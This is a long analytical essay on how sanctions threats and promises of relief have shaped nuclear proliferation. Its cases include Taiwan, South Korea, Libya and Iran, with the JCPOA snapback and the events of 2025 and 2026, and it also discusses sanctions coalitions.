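Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons after China, which claims the island, tested its first bomb in 1964. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), lists Taiwan with India, Japan and Australia as countries that began moving towards an arsenal after that test. Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium. It also tried to buy a reprocessing plant in Europe, but the United States helped to block the purchase, and Taiwan then built a small reprocessing laboratory. These steps were hard to reconcile with its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had ratified in 1970.

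In 1976, after reports of secret reprocessing, American diplomats confronted Taiwan's government. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that September that Taiwan would do no reprocessing. American officials did not believe the work had stopped. The following year they demanded that Taiwan close the laboratory and temporarily shut down the research reactor, and Taiwan complied.

Taiwan was in a poor position to refuse American demands. American companies were building its nuclear power stations, and the United States supplied their fuel. Taiwan also relied on the United States for weapons, a defence treaty and a large share of its export sales. The United States could do enormous damage by withdrawing cooperation, and it got most of what it wanted by threatening to do so.

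In the 1980s Taiwan's scientists tried again and began building another small facility for extracting plutonium. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with his evidence. The Americans then insisted that Taiwan dismantle the new facility and shut the research reactor permanently, and it did.

This history supports Miller's argument in one way, since a dependent state did stop under threat. But the United States had to intervene repeatedly over more than a decade to make the threat work, and the last time it relied on a spy. Robert Pape judged that Taiwan's promise to stop reprocessing was no real concession, which was reasonable based on the 1970s alone, but the concession was real by 1988.

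It is also unclear what Taiwan's leaders expected. Miller thinks they underestimated the risk of sanctions when they began. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the discussion published by Saunders and colleagues, suggests that they may have believed the early threats and carried on anyway. They might have feared that the United States would abandon them even if they obeyed, or thought they could keep the work secret. The fear of abandonment was reasonable, because the United States broke off diplomatic relations in 1979 and ended the defence treaty a year later. Miller accepts that he judged threats mainly by how the targets behaved, partly because few of their internal documents are available.

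South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship and loans for nuclear power stations. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, months before the Symington amendment became law. The executive branch could evidently threaten a dependent ally credibly without help from Congress. The laws probably mattered more for governments that had not yet received a private warning.

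### Other explanations for the decline

Some states may have stopped wanting nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." They treat sanctions as secondary and argue that a state seeks the bomb when it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers, and gets it only if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, to survive the years before the weapon is ready. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, coded each candidate state's level of threat, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection its allies gave it.

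Lower demand probably explains a good part of the decline in places such as South America, where Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry in the 1980s. It explains the decline less well in South Korea and Taiwan, which remained in serious danger. The end of the Cold War cannot explain a decline that began about ten years earlier.

The effect of alliances is harder to separate from that of sanctions. A country with many American troops and a lot of American aid has much to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has a protector and so less need for a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence captures both the vulnerability and the protection. In *Atomic assurance*, a study of American alliances, Lanoszka (2018) concludes that American coercion did less to prevent proliferation than many scholars think, and that troops stationed in the region did a lot to make American guarantees believable.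 But he agrees with Miller that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop it later, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States provides the best leverage for stopping it.

Timing is the main argument for Miller's view here. The United States had most of its alliances by the mid-1950s, so if protection alone were enough, dependent states should have abstained all along, and several did not. This does not quite settle the matter, because the protection varied. Allies in Asia had reason to doubt it in the early 1970s, when American forces were leaving Vietnam and some were leaving South Korea. They had less reason after 1979, when President Jimmy Carter suspended his plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops from South Korea. *Securing guarantees*, a thesis from the University of Texas, treats the two tools as substitutes,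 with great powers threatening sanctions where they can impose them and offering stronger guarantees where they cannot. Some of the restraint that Miller credits to threats may therefore be due to promises Washington made at the same time.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only six years before the first of the American laws. Fuhrmann pointed out that a statistical comparison of the years before and after 1976 might partly measure the effect of the treaty. Miller replied that one of his models included treaty membership, and that both membership and dependence on the United States significantly reduced the odds that a state would seek the bomb. He added that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough on its own.

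That last point is weaker than it looks, because none of the four had ratified the treaty when it started its programme. Their cases are therefore little evidence of whether membership restrains members. Iran and Iraq are better evidence for Miller, because both were members when they began their programmes in the 1980s. Taiwan was also a member and kept returning to plutonium, which is further evidence against the idea that signing was enough.

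Exporting states also tightened their rules in the mid-1970s, when they set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Macdonald noted that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of American sanctions. Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same discussion, argued that American policy looks worse when suppliers are considered, since Washington struggled throughout the 1970s to restrain French and West German exports. Miller answered that European allies had sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and that there is no clear case of a state-backed sale from Europe afterwards. He also asked why export controls would hold back only countries close to the United States, when the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group. The most likely answer is that a shortage of suppliers slows every programme, but only states that depend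 on American protection also have to fear losing it.

Sarkar's other main objection is that the United States applied the policy selectively, though it was meant to be universal. Carter authorised nuclear fuel shipments to India despite a 1978 law restricting them, and Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war and kept quiet about a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979. Miller conceded the inconsistencies but pointed to how much had changed since the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States rarely threatened sanctions and considered helping France to build its arsenal.

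Both can be right, because a threat does not have to be certain to deter. In the earlier example, sanctions costing 40 deterred the government once it put their chance above one half. For a state that stood to lose 80, any chance above one in four would be enough. Waivers for Pakistan and India could therefore weaken the threat without making it useless against a country as exposed as Taiwan.

The claim that American threats deterred some dependent states looks sound. The claim that they account for most of the decline is plausible but much less certain, because it rests on about a dozen programmes and several things changed at once.

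### What other states added

The credible threat came mostly from the United States. Congress wrote the penalties, presidents decided when to waive them, and the target stood to lose American aid, weapons, fuel and protection. The UN Security Council played almost no part. Apart from an arms embargo on South Africa, its first sanctions on a nuclear programme after the US laws of the 1970s came with Iraq's defeat in 1991.

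Other governments still contributed. The treaty set a standard of conduct that made it easier for Washington to justify punishing a friend, and IAEA inspectors raised the chance of catching a violator. The suppliers made it harder to replace American technology with another country's. Andrew Coe, drawing on his research with Jane Vaynman, argues that the Soviet Union mattered most. If the United States had let its friends build bombs, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same, and both superpowers would have been worse off, so they cooperated to stop everybody. Moscow also restrained countries where Washington had little economic leverage, such as those in Eastern Europe.

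Some wider evidence suggests that international backing helps sanctions succeed. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) analysed threats and imposed sanctions separately, using a data set on economic sanctions in general. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the involvement of an international institution and severe costs for the target were both associated with success at every stage they examined. The association with institutions may partly arise because they tend to join in when a case is already strong and few governments object.

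A multilateral threat raises the damage that sanctions would do, because the target loses more of its trade and has fewer other trading partners. It may also lower the chance that sanctions are imposed, because more governments have to agree. If one country's sanctions would do 40 units of damage and have a 75 per cent chance of being imposed, the expected damage is 30. If collective sanctions would do 80 units but have only a 30 per cent chance, the expected damage is 24, so the harsher threat would deter less. Multilateral backing is most valuable against states that do little business with the United States, because they can ignore American sanctions even when those are certain.

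A threat of sanctions that depends on one country weakens if that country's position does. Bell (2023) puts material power first among the foundations of American success against proliferation, and argues that these foundations are now eroding. A country that sells most of its exports to China and buys its reactors from Russia has less reason to worry about a US law. The Security Council has not set a standing penalty for the next state that starts a programme. In Resolution 1887 of 2009 it undertook to address "without delay" any state's notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but it did not say what it would do.

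## Stopping a programme under way: why promised relief must be believed

A government that threatens sanctions to stop a weapons programme also implicitly promises to spare a state that stops, because the threat only works if stopping avoids the punishment. Governments usually try hard to make the threat believable and give less thought to the promise. The promise matters most once a programme is under way, because by then the target is probably already under sanctions and has to give up something real in return for relief that could later be withdrawn.

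In a short commentary, Monteiro wrote that America must persuade its opponents that they "will be punished if and only if they defy us". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) develop the idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* and argue that the credibility of a promise of restraint depends on the sender's power and reputation. A very strong state can easily carry out its threats, but its power can also make its promises harder to believe, because it can just as easily make new demands once the target has disarmed.

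### When a sanctioned state stops

Let r be the chance, in the target's own estimate, that relief will come and last if it stops. S is the cost of the sanctions, and N is the net value of continuing: what the capability is worth, allowing for the chance of failure, minus the cost of finishing it. A state that continues gets N but bears the sanctions, so it ends up with N − S. A state that stops loses nothing if relief comes and S if it does not, so its expected loss is (1 − r) × S. Stopping is the better choice if −(1 − r) × S is greater than N − S, which simplifies to

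r × S > N

The government in the earlier example had a 70 per cent chance of getting a bomb worth 100 and still had 10 to spend, so continuing is worth 60 to it without sanctions. If the sanctions cost 100, continuing leaves it with −40. If it thinks relief has a 50 per cent chance, stopping leaves it with −50 on average, so it continues. At 80 per cent, stopping leaves it with −20 on average, so it stops. The two choices are equal at 60 per cent, so the government stops only if it thinks relief is more likely than that.

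If the sanctions cost less than 60, even a promise the target fully believes will not stop the programme. If they cost 200, the target will stop if it believes the chance of relief is just above 30 per cent. Harsher sanctions therefore lower the belief required, but they are often harder to lift. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. He explains in his conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, that the steps a government takes to make its threats more severe and believable also undermine its assurances. Suppose the sender raises the cost from 100 to 150 with a law that only its legislature can repeal. The belief required falls from 60 to 40 per cent. But if the new law cuts the target's actual belief from 65 to 35 per cent, a state that would have stopped now carries on.

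The condition also assumes that the sanctions will last if the state continues its programme. If the state sees a 10 per cent chance that they will collapse, its expected loss from continuing falls to 90, and it will stop only if it thinks relief is more than 70 per cent likely.

Senders can also offer an inducement, such as fuel or aid. An inducement worth 20, delivered along with the relief, would lower the required belief from 60 to 50 per cent. Miller considers inducements less effective than sanctions. Andrew Coe disputes this in the discussion published by Saunders and colleagues, arguing that inducements are the mirror image of sanctions and should work under matching conditions. If he is right, an offer of aid has the same weakness as an offer of relief, because the target has to believe that it will arrive.

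### What a demand for regime change does

If the sender wants to remove the target's government, the condition becomes much harder to meet. The ruler will expect sanctions to continue even if the programme stops, so r falls. The weapon also becomes more valuable as protection, so N rises.

A ruler may also fear that disarming will make him easier to overthrow. Suppose he values keeping power, and perhaps his life, at 1,000. If stopping the programme raises his chance of being overthrown by three percentage points, his expected loss from stopping grows by 30, and he will stop only if he is more than 90 per cent sure of relief. If it raises the chance by five points, the expected loss grows by 50, and he will not stop even if relief is certain.

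A threat of force has the opposite effect if the ruler can avoid the attack by stopping. If continuing raises his chance of overthrow by three percentage points, the required belief falls to 30 per cent. The sender therefore has to convince him that it will attack if he continues and leave him alone if he stops. This is difficult if its politicians keep calling for his removal.

Alexander (2012), an American army officer, reached a similar conclusion from the cases of South Africa, Libya and Iraq in his master's thesis, *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*. He found that threats of regime change can give leaders a reason not to change course, especially when Congress adds conditions unrelated to weapons to sanctions imposed over weapons, and that security assurances can help.

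### Libya, 2003 and 2011

Libya is the usual example of a state that gave up its weapons programmes in return for sanctions relief. It was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. The sanctions against it were mainly a response to terrorism. The United States banned nearly all trade with Libya in 1986, and the Security Council banned arms sales and flights in 1992 after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

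Libya had evidence that concessions would bring relief. The Council suspended its sanctions in April 1999, as soon as Libya handed over the suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. Libya would pay $4 million of that when the UN sanctions ended, another $4 million when the American sanctions ended, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Each side could therefore withhold something until the other acted.

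Libya began secret talks with British and American officials about its weapons in March 2003. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks the United States had flown out the most sensitive nuclear equipment. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

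Libya's case fits the condition well. Many of the centrifuges were still in their crates and a bomb was years away, so Libya had little to gain by continuing. The Council had already shown that it would lift sanctions, and the American and British negotiators were not asking Gaddafi to step down. But the talks began in the same month as the invasion of Iraq, and the interception exposed the programme, so fear may have mattered as much as the prospect of relief. Fear was probably not the only motive, because Libyan envoys had already offered to discuss chemical weapons in 1999.

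In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. The intervention responded to his treatment of his own people, not to any weapons, and the relief he had earned in 2004 had lasted almost seven years. That distinction would hardly reassure a ruler considering a similar bargain. Gaddafi had also received informal security assurances in 2003, as Miller pointed out for CNAS, and a Western air campaign later helped to overthrow him.

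That March, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, drew much the same lesson. Both governments already wanted to keep their programmes, so their remarks do not show that what happened in Libya changed their minds. It is also unclear whether keeping his programme would have saved Gaddafi. A half-built enrichment plant would not have deterred NATO, and nobody knows how far his engineers would have got in seven more years.

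### Iran: pressure and the deal of 2015

An Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building nuclear facilities in secret, including one to enrich uranium. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council adopted six resolutions over the next four years.

| Resolution | Main content |
|---|---|
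| 1696 (July 2006) | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, without yet imposing penalties |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Banned supplies for enrichment and missiles, froze assets and set up a sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Imposed the first travel bans and called for some cargo inspections |
| 1835 (September 2008) | Repeated the demands without new penalties |
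| 1929 (June 2010) | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and its ballistic missile tests |

The UN measures mainly targeted the programme, while American and European sanctions did more damage to the economy. By 2012 the United States was penalising foreign banks that handled Iranian oil payments, and the European Union had stopped buying the oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. Meanwhile, the number of installed centrifuges grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

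Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. It also agreed to a much smaller stockpile, fewer working centrifuges and closer inspection. According to American officials, these limits increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, Iran would get relief from the UN, European and American sanctions imposed over its nuclear programme.

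All three terms of the condition had moved in favour of a deal. The sanctions had become much more expensive for Iran. The United States had dropped its demand that Iran give up all enrichment, so Iran had less to lose by agreeing. Washington had also delivered the limited relief in an interim deal of November 2013, which gave Iran some reason to believe in more. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) takes the bargaining as evidence that assurance is effective. Assurance probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from one case in which all three terms changed together.

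### How the sanctions could return without a veto

The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It would end its sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, and it would close the file after ten years if they had not returned. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore invented a procedure, known as snapback, in which a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*, set out how it works:

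1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of a commitment.
2. A Council member submits a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

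In an ordinary vote, Russia could have vetoed a proposal to restore the sanctions. Under this procedure, the Council voted on a proposal to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing it, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. Even without a veto, the proposal would fail if it received fewer than nine votes.

Snapback made it safer for Western governments to offer relief, but made that relief less secure for Iran. Suppose Iran thought that each of the three Western permanent members had an independent 10 per cent chance of restoring the sanctions without good cause. The chance that none would do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Iran's main protection was that it could stop keeping its commitments if another party broke theirs. Since it had stored most of its centrifuges instead of destroying them, it could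 resume enrichment fairly quickly.

### The American withdrawal

Iran's relief from American sanctions depended heavily on the president, because Barack Obama had mostly waived the sanctions and Congress had not repealed them. Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions that year. He objected that some of the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

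The UN and European sanctions stayed lifted, but this was worth much less to Iran once the United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to preserve trade. It began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. This is what we would expect if a state accepts limits only when it believes it will get the promised relief, because Iran had complied and still lost most of its relief.

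In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant in the deal and had no right to use it, and the Council took no action. Sievers and Daws had described the same disagreement between Washington and the Europeans in January 2020.

President Joe Biden's government tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president, and the Americans answered that no president could give one. The talks failed partly for other reasons, including a dispute over the IAEA's investigation of undeclared nuclear material. But by insisting on the guarantee, Iran was delaying sanctions relief it wanted, so the demand is better evidence of lost trust than a speech about Libya.

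### The return of UN sanctions in September 2025

The United States and Iran were negotiating again in June 2025 when the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before another round of talks, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July, according to the text of an IAEA report that Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

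The right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Without an extension, they notified the Council in August, while they could still use snapback.

On 19 September only four Security Council members, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, voted to continue the relief, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, as the United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote* records. Both drafts failed for lack of votes, without a veto.

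The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September 2025. Russia and China deny that snapback took place and say that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. Russia had argued before the first vote that the three European states had chronically violated the deal and had no grounds for using the procedure. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Britain replied that the resolution required only a participant's notification.

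The wording supports Britain, because the Council let a participant start the procedure if it believed there had been a breach, without having to prove the breach or have a good record itself. China was right that the United States had abandoned the deal first, but that bears more on who was to blame for the crisis than on whether the procedure was valid.

The dispute has had practical effects, because the Council still needs agreement to carry out the old resolutions that snapback restored. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that Resolution 2231 did not explicitly deal with the return of the sanctions committee, though they presumed that it would come back. The Secretariat restored the committee's website and sanctions list, but Russia and China have blocked its work, including its regular report to the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate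 Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In June 2026 they could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, because a vote on the agenda is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that on 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, which had 11 votes in favour.

### War, and the position in December 2026

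The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Trump said his chief aim was to stop Iran from building a bomb, but Khamenei's successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, would have good reason to doubt a promise that America wanted only nuclear limits.

A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. Shortly before the signing, an American official said that Iran would get no economic benefits until inspectors had verified its compliance (IANS, *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies*, 2026). But on 22 June the United States waived sanctions on Iranian oil sales, as promised in the memorandum (ABC News, *US issues sanctions waivers on Iranian oil following MOU with Iran*, 2026). The agreement soon collapsed over control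 of the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, and fighting resumed in July. By late September Trump was denying reports that he would ease sanctions in return for nuclear concessions (Holland and AlaaElDin, *Qatari mediators press peace deal between US and Iran*, 2026).

US-Iran talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, with an American naval blockade of Iran's ports in place, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Each side wants the other to act first. The Business Times' *US, Iran edge closer to deal* reported that Iran sent Washington a nuclear proposal in November, but that a senior Iranian security official said "paper commitments" were not enough and practical American steps had to come before new diplomacy. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption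 in Iran* reports that the three countries say inspections can resume only after the fighting ends and Iran has convincing guarantees against another attack. The American position in June was that relief must follow verified compliance, which requires inspectors.

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but never let the IAEA inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes clearly constrained the programme. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks, and the IAEA can no longer confirm that none of it has gone to military use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This does not show that Iran is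 building a bomb, and the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said there is no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites.

### Has punishment after concessions weakened later threats?

Miller argued in 2019 that the United States had seriously damaged its sanctions threats by punishing adversaries that had limited their programmes, citing Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. The more often this happens, the less reason the next target has to think that stopping will help. In the condition, r falls below N ÷ S, and the sender can then make the sanctions more painful and still get no concession.

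One objection is that these governments brought the punishment on themselves. North Korea secretly worked on enrichment while its plutonium programme was frozen under a 1994 agreement with the United States. After Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new government found chemical shells that he had never declared. In June 2025 the IAEA found against Iran over years of poor cooperation on undeclared nuclear material and activities. If states imposing sanctions punish only those that cheat, an honest state has nothing to fear, and enforcement may even make the promise of relief clearer.

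One can test this reply by asking whether the state would have escaped punishment if it had complied fully. North Korea might have, although Miller answers that the United States had repeatedly delayed benefits it owed before North Korea began enriching in secret. Libya's hidden shells cannot explain the intervention, because Western governments did not know about them at the time. The reply is weakest for Iran in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions even though inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. It is stronger for 2025, because Iran had by then enriched uranium far beyond ordinary civilian need and obstructed inspectors, though it did most of this after losing sanctions relief.

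The damage to later threats is real but hard to measure. Iran's demand for a guarantee in 2021 suggests that it had learned to distrust American promises. But Kim Jong Un asked for sanctions relief in Hanoi after both the Libyan intervention and Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal, so he evidently still saw some value in an American promise, though not enough to give up his weapons for it.

Miller suggested three remedies. Presidents should consult Congress more closely, perhaps by giving it a chance to vote a deal down. They should make relief prompt and useful, for example by offering export credits and telling companies clearly what trade is legal. They should also put the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, even if that means lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

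The first remedy would probably not be enough. Congress failed to reject the Iran deal in 2015, but many members remained opposed, and Trump could still withdraw three years later. Even a treaty would not fully solve the problem, since George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. Prompt relief looks more promising because a state that has already sold its oil or recovered its frozen money keeps that benefit even if sanctions return. But the sender also loses the money if the target cheats, so both sides would probably have to proceed in small steps, as Libya and the United States did over the Lockerbie payments.

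## Coalitions, vetoes and third states that keep trading

A government that imposes sanctions alone can tighten or lift them whenever it likes. With partners it can do the target more harm, but it has to agree on terms with them and trust them to enforce those terms. Until the 2000s, most statistical studies found that coalitions did no better than single states, and several found that they did worse. Coalitions are harder to build when the target is a permanent member of the Security Council or is protected by one, because the Council then cannot oblige anyone to join.

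### What partners add and what they cost

A target under sanctions from one country can often trade with others. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, explains that for ordinary commodities, a sanctioning country can worsen the prices its target faces only if it has more than half of the capacity to produce a good, and few countries have that large a share for any good. Partners close off the target's alternatives, share the cost of the sanctions, and make it harder for the target's leaders to dismiss the sanctions as one rival's bullying.

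The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier compared the effects of multilateral and American sanctions using data on 160 countries between 1976 and 2012. They estimated that multilateral sanctions cut a target's annual economic growth per head by more than two percentage points for about ten years. American sanctions alone cut it by one point or less for about seven years.

Building a coalition takes time. The Clinton administration spent more than a year trying to win Security Council support for sanctions on North Korea before it reached an agreement with the country in 1994. Coalition partners may also want to demand less. Colin Kahl, an American official who worked on the 2015 Iran deal, recalled that the other governments had no appetite for demanding that Iran permanently dismantle its civilian nuclear plants, according to *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter,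 2023). Demanding less may have lost nothing, because Iran would probably have refused a harsher demand.

A coalition can also become too rigid to bargain. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands. The governments opposing it had united around the principle that no state may seize another's territory, so they could hardly accept. But when Drezner tested for a general pattern, he found no sign that appeals to sovereignty make sanctions last longer.

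### Why some coalitions did worse than one state

In January 1980, President Carter restricted American grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, promised not to take advantage. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada also began selling more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981.

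When more suppliers stop selling to a sanctioned state, any supplier that still sells can charge more. Every coalition member therefore has a reason to leave and to suspect that the others will, and a target that expects this has a reason to wait. Drezner calls such defection backsliding and thinks it explains why sanctions coalitions have often achieved less than hoped.

He tested the idea on 110 cases, mostly from the list that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had compiled. The main sender had no help in 61 of them and significant help in only ten. He scored cooperation (C) from 1 for none to 4 for significant, and set I at 1 if an international organisation called for or enforced the sanctions and at 0 if not. Leaving out his other variables, the results for the size of the target's concessions were

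index = −0.594 × C − 1.396 × I + 0.915 × C × I

where a higher index makes a large concession more likely. A state acting alone, without an organisation behind it, scores −0.59. A broad coalition scores −2.38 without an organisation and −0.11 with one.

The evidence against informal coalitions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for formal ones, which do only slightly better than a single state. Formal coalitions do somewhat better than this in practice, because the formula holds economic damage equal and broad coalitions usually do more damage. Informal coalitions still do worst after allowing for this. But there were only ten cases of significant cooperation, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result.

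Broad coalitions cost the target about 3.3 per cent of its national product without an organisation and 3.7 per cent with one. These losses are so similar that smuggling does not seem to be the main problem. If targets conceded less to coalitions without an organisation, it was probably because they expected those coalitions to collapse.

An international organisation can make a sanctions coalition less likely to collapse by compensating members that lose trade, such as Jordan and Turkey when they joined the sanctions on Iraq. Its backing also gives governments a justification for resisting lobbies at home. In 1993–94 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because of embarrassing financial links between its political parties and an association of Korean residents.

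In *Coercive cooperation*, Lisa Martin (1992) studied the same difficulty from the leading sender's side, using game theory, 99 cases since 1945 and four case studies. The leader can offer its partners rewards or threaten them with penalties, but they have to believe it will follow through. They are more likely to believe it if it bears heavy costs itself and works through an institution, where going back on its word would be embarrassing. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin (1993) found that costly sanctions were associated with high cooperation. This may be partly because governments accept higher costs in the cases that alarm everybody.

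Two of her case studies date from 1982. That year the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, although it had resumed its own grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. European governments told their companies to deliver, and Reagan gave up the effort in November. Britain won more support when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. Its commitment was clear because it was about to fight a war over them, and it worked through the European Community, which banned Argentine imports within about two weeks. Italy and Ireland dropped out in May, but the other members kept the ban.

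### What the larger dataset changed

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with a newer dataset of 888 threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000. They found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. The number of issues in dispute and whether an institution was involved best explained the pattern. If one sender cares mainly about missiles and another about human rights, the target can satisfy one and split the coalition, unless an institution holds the senders to a joint demand.

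In a 2013 study, Bapat and colleagues tested 18 possible explanations for what makes sanctions effective by running a regression for every combination of them, 262,143 in all. Institutional involvement held up at every stage, but having several senders did not. This fits Drezner's view that extra coalition members help mainly if something keeps them together.

Part of the disagreement between the older and newer studies may come from the periods they cover. A tally in Cato Unbound allows a rough comparison:

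| | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 10 successes in 19 cases | 11 in 54 |
| United States with others | 7 in 17 | 25 in 57 |

American sanctions imposed with partners succeeded at about the same rate in both periods, while the success rate of those the United States imposed alone fell from about half to a fifth. Once Europe and Japan had recovered from the Second World War, a target could more easily replace American goods and credit. Drezner's cases include the earlier period, when sanctions imposed alone succeeded more often, but Bapat and Morgan's do not.

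The newer dataset also counts a negotiated settlement as a success and includes many ordinary trade disputes. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a later version, in which 48 per cent of the 1,412 cases concern trade alone. A government will give up a tariff far more readily than a weapon, so the success rates are weak evidence about weapons programmes. The finding about institutions probably applies better to them, because members of any coalition have to trust one another.

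### Third states that profit

A country that never joined the sanctions can also defeat them. In his book *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early separates governments that help a target for political reasons, usually with aid, from those whose companies trade with it for profit. The Soviet Union subsidised Cuba for decades at great expense. Dubai made money as a trading hub for Iran, although the United Arab Emirates depends on American protection.

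Early found that America's allies were often among the countries trading most profitably with the targets of US sanctions. They have large, open economies, and they can expect the United States to hesitate before punishing a friend. A government that counts on its allies to make sanctions work may therefore find that their trade with the target weakens the sanctions.

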